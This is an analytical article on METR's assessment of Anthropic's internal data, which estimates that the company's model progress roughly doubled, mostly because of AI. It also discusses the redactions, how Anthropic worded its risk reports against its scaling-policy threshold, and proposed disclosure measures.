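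## An outside assessment using Anthropic's internal data

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR compared Anthropic's public record with scores the company had not published. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up. Readers can check only part of the assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

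### What METR could see

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny, the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says it also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

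*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the scores in Anthropic's records. Any mistake in how Anthropic ran its tests would have carried over into METR's estimate. Anthropic could also refuse individual data requests, although METR received more data than it had expected.

An unreleased model has no release date, so METR dated it by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. The choice of date can affect the result. Suppose a company's models gain 15 index points a year and staff get each one two months before the public. If an analyst dates public models by release and unreleased ones by staff access, the unreleased models will sit 2.5 points above the public trend even though progress hasn't sped up. The newest models are the most likely to be unreleased, so the end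 of the chart will look too steep. Dating every model by staff access avoids this.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

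Chan and Huamani noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. A finding of fast progress might please investors and worry regulators, so it isn't clear which finding the company would have preferred. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration.

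### How much faster the scores rose

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old trend was about 15 points a year.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, and not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from an assumption about how hard the tasks in each benchmark are.

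That assumption matters most near the top of a test. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 96% to 98%. If the remaining questions are far harder than the rest, the model must have improved a great deal to answer half of them. If they are only slightly harder, a small improvement would have been enough. The scores alone don't show which is true, so an analyst has to assume how difficulty is spread across the questions. When METR varied this and other choices, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also approaching the maximum, so the assumption affects the estimate more with each new model.

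METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny summarises METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the 1.9 reflects scores catching up with those abilities. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' scores would then have been too high in the earlier period, and a trend that includes them would understate the acceleration.

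The overall judgement of "about twice" also drew on evidence other than AECI, much of it now redacted. Most but not all of the team agreed with the judgement. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and it limited the claim to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade.

### What the unreleased models added

Mowshowitz writes that the unreleased models continued to pull away from the old trend, which makes it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Someone could argue that if they had only the public models to go on.

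The unreleased models changed the estimated slope much less. Mowshowitz compares METR's 1.9 with a figure of about 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Both figures fall inside METR's interval, and they come from different organisations at different dates, so the unreleased models may not account for the whole difference.

The unreleased models were also not far ahead of what customers could buy. dprkay noticed that on METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of another unreleased model each share a date with a public model and score 1.6 or 1.7 points higher. At 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The gap is consistent with Mowshowitz's earlier estimate that Model 2 was about a month ahead.

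Anthropic was not holding back a generation of models, at least none that METR put on its chart. Outsiders were mainly missing data points rather than progress. With a few extra models, METR could distinguish a new slope from a one-time jump some months before it could have done so from public scores alone.

The extra models don't rule out a mixture of the two. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope fitted well, and thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. If that is right, METR's single straight line from October 2025 combines a jump, a moderate acceleration and a stronger one, so its slope doesn't describe any particular month very well.

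### How much of the change came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgement, so only parts of the argument are public.

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had begun to scale up its training compute faster than before. It accepted that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Hiring may have been one of them. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring, one of whom considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

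The public evidence that AI contributed to the speed-up consists largely of what staff told METR. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI's help they now test far more ideas. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If AI did double the pace, it did so mainly by helping people work. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of how much of the speed-up came from AI.

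The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the causes multiply instead of adding, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Both are close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from the same report. METR's uncertainty about the total speedup affects the result more than the choice between adding and multiplying. With the additive method, AI's contribution would be 1.24 if the total were 1.3, and 2.6 if the total were 3.

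Applying the 80% to the whole year since October 2025 would also be wrong, because the 1.9 is an average over 12 months and METR thinks the causes changed during that time. Lifland and colleagues tried a forecast in which AI sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 by November. With figures like these, most of AI's effect would have come too late to influence more than a few of the models on the chart.

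Much of the remaining disagreement concerns experiment compute. METR's public statement excludes faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's objection was about chips for testing ideas. He put AI's share of the acceleration below half. The two estimates may differ partly in how they assign credit. If AI makes researchers faster and so the company buys them more chips, one analyst could attribute the result of those extra chips to AI and another to spending. METR saw how Anthropic's training compute was divided between different kinds of training, so it may have had the data to settle this, but readers can't tell.

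### The twelvefold polls

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that in October the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work on average. This doesn't contradict a twofold gain in capability progress, since labour is only one of the things that improve a model.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted by adding an emoji to a message, which usually lets everyone see how their colleagues have voted. People who enjoy working with AI may also be more likely to answer. A few extreme answers can also distort an average. If nine people report a factor of 3 and one reports 93, the average is 12, which is far from anyone's answer.

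The poll question was also about speed rather than value. In METR's survey of technical workers that spring, the median person reported a threefold gain in speed but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times. If the same proportions held at Anthropic, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean a gain in value of about 5.6 to 8 times. Cotra estimated that a doubling would need researchers to work about ten times faster, and she thought the polls lined up surprisingly well with that figure. After this discount, the polls fall somewhat short of it, but neither the poll results nor her estimate is firm enough for the match or the shortfall to mean much.

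### Whether the earlier pace was unusually slow

The ratio of new pace to old can be high because the old pace was slow, and METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, a new pace of 29 would be 1.6 times as fast.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, makes the most developed argument of this kind. The near-doubling of pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, nostalgebraist points out. OpenAI then set most of the records, and Anthropic's models showed no such change. Anthropic's own trend bent upwards in late 2025, by about the same factor, and the bend is visible in public scores. Each company sped up once. Few people credited coding agents with the change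 at OpenAI, because agents in 2024 were too weak. Perhaps, then, Anthropic's bend was the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year late.

METR's view is partly compatible with this, as it also thinks that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. The two views differ on what has kept the pace high since, and they lead to different predictions about the next few models. If Anthropic gained from a new kind of training, its scores should follow a straight line at the new slope, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is doing more of the research with every model, the slope should keep increasing. dprkay reads the chart as showing a faster pace in the most recent months, which would support the AI explanation, but acknowledges that the pattern could be noise.

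A late start with reinforcement learning could also have caused the initial acceleration without being able to sustain it. Sustaining a doubled pace takes a growing research effort, which AI could have supplied in 2026 even if it contributed little to the initial acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy depends on the choice of baseline. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company has to judge whether AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research and not from more compute or other inputs. A slow period is therefore the wrong baseline if Anthropic ever sustained a faster one. Cotra concludes from METR's report that the company has already met the test.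 nostalgebraist argues that AI did not cause the change, which would put that conclusion in doubt.

### Gradable tasks and a single company

AECI consists of tasks that someone can grade, and the agents that failed at open-ended research in 2026 did well on much of the engineering involved. So a doubling on AECI might come with a smaller improvement in research judgement. METR called the link between its figures and wider real-world ability uncertain. Two weeks later, METR's Kinniment and colleagues wrote that research-related abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. They were studying public models, which anyone can test.

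Evidence from other companies suggests the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work can be very wide. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the time horizons predicted from models' ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI's use on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

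A constant gap would not affect an estimate of acceleration, because benchmark horizons that were always 33 times too long would still grow at the right rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. This finding is a reason not to use Anthropic's index points to forecast what AI will do in an office. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's research, because it comes from other companies and because people there may have started giving their agents harder work.

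Lifland and colleagues nevertheless named METR's report as the biggest single reason for changing their forecasts. They now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI and be better off. Previously, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. METR examined one company during one period, and the 1.4 it obtained with all developers' models is not an estimate of what is happening inside any other company.

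### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it had seen but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore cannot verify METR's finding that no clear bottleneck stood in the way of further acceleration.

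Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions publicly. He repeated the company's argument that the details could help other developers speed up, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much.

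Anthropic's argument makes sense for some evidence. If Anthropic revealed that most of its gain had come from one stage of training, competitors would know where to look. The argument is less convincing for a single ratio or a count of researchers, which would reveal little about method. What counts as sensitive can also change quickly. METR had seen measures of pretraining, and Anthropic published its own pretraining loss trend a month later, after OpenAI had published one.

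Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. METR may be more confident in some conclusions than its published case shows, but it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure about it. The redacted evidence may therefore not be decisive. METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

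METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and making models safe, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. No one outside the company has therefore confirmed its estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", as it had before. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less confident in the rating this time, because models had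 reached the top of its best task-based tests.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

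From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". Both phrases describe the same estimate, but they leave different impressions, particularly because the company's own threshold is a factor of 2. The estimate is less than 2% below that threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely.

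Anthropic's public sentence did match its best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Later statements moved closer to 2. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks would bring progress that used to take more than seven months.

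The private report contained something METR had asked for. When METR (2026) reviewed the previous report in May, it recommended evidence that would give earlier warning than a staff survey. It also criticized Anthropic for considering only the full automation of research and overlooking a large acceleration before that point. By August, Anthropic was estimating the acceleration and had a leading indicator for it, but shared the details only privately.

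### What regular disclosure would need to include

A company would have to report internal index scores on a fixed schedule to reveal a hidden gain sooner. If it chose when to report, it could wait until it had a good model, or decide not to report after getting one. The reports would need to cover every model that most staff can use, including any the company doesn't plan to sell, and give the date staff got each one. The company would also have to use the same benchmarks in every report, or rescore older models whenever it added new tests.

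Such reports would remove the release delay, but outsiders would still have to wait for models to accumulate. With a new model every three months and a typical error of 2 points per score, three models give a rough indication that a pace of 15 points a year has doubled. Outsiders would have that indication six months after the first of the faster models if the company published each score as soon as staff had the model, or after a year with a six-month release delay. Publishing the score on each benchmark, and not just the index, would also let others try different assumptions about difficulty. Changing those assumptions moved METR's estimate from 1.1 to 2.9.

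An index shows that the pace has changed but not why. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what the effects are. Eight of them bear on the questions that METR's readers could not settle.

| Proposed measure | Question it could help answer | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How the company divides its compute | Did extra chips for experiments cause the gain? | Cheaper experiments can mean more research on fewer chips |
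| Number of researchers | Did hiring cause it? | An exceptional hire counts the same as a beginner |
| How researchers spend their time | What do people do with the hours AI saves? | Time spent correcting AI's mistakes can pass for research |
| Staff surveys | Which teams feel the benefit first? | People misjudge their own speed |
| Tests of models on research tasks | Could AI do the work, even if staff don't yet use it that way? | Scores reach the maximum, and open-ended work is hard to mark |
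| Trials of people with and without AI | How much time does AI really save? | Those who gain most may refuse to work without it |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital | Are machines replacing labour? | The share also rises when chips become dearer |
| AI's use in important decisions | Has AI moved from writing code to choosing what to study? | A person who approves every suggestion still appears to be deciding |

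Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on research computing and $2 billion on researchers, so capital is 80% of the total. If chip prices rise by half and the company buys the same number, capital's share rises to 86% even though AI is doing no more of the work. Counting the chips would show that the increase came from prices. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together, so that each can make up for the others' faults.

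Together, the measures could have narrowed the disagreement over METR's 80%. If the index had risen twice as fast as before while the number of researchers and the chips available for experiments grew no faster, hiring and spending would be poor explanations for the change. Better methods that people found without AI would remain a possible explanation. To judge whether they were the cause, outsiders would need to know how researchers spent their time and which decisions they had left to AI.

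Companies could begin by reporting headcount, the division of compute and capital's share of spending, which Chan and colleagues consider fairly easy to report. Records of researchers' time take more effort, and trials take much more. Outsiders can estimate compute and headcount from public sources, as Epoch AI already does for compute, but those estimates come too late and are too rough to reveal a change within a few months.

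Commercial secrecy will limit what companies publish, and Chan and colleagues suggest giving some figures only to auditors or government officials. Mowshowitz would go further by having Congress demand the unredacted METR report, an idea he takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper. Under either proposal, a few people would learn of an acceleration early, but everyone else would depend on them to disclose it, much as they now depend on METR.

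Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could collect figures confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry. That would protect each company's methods, but it could hide a speedup at a single company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace and the other four stayed the same, the industry average would rise by only 20%. Publishing the fastest company's pace alongside the average, without naming the company, would reveal the doubling.
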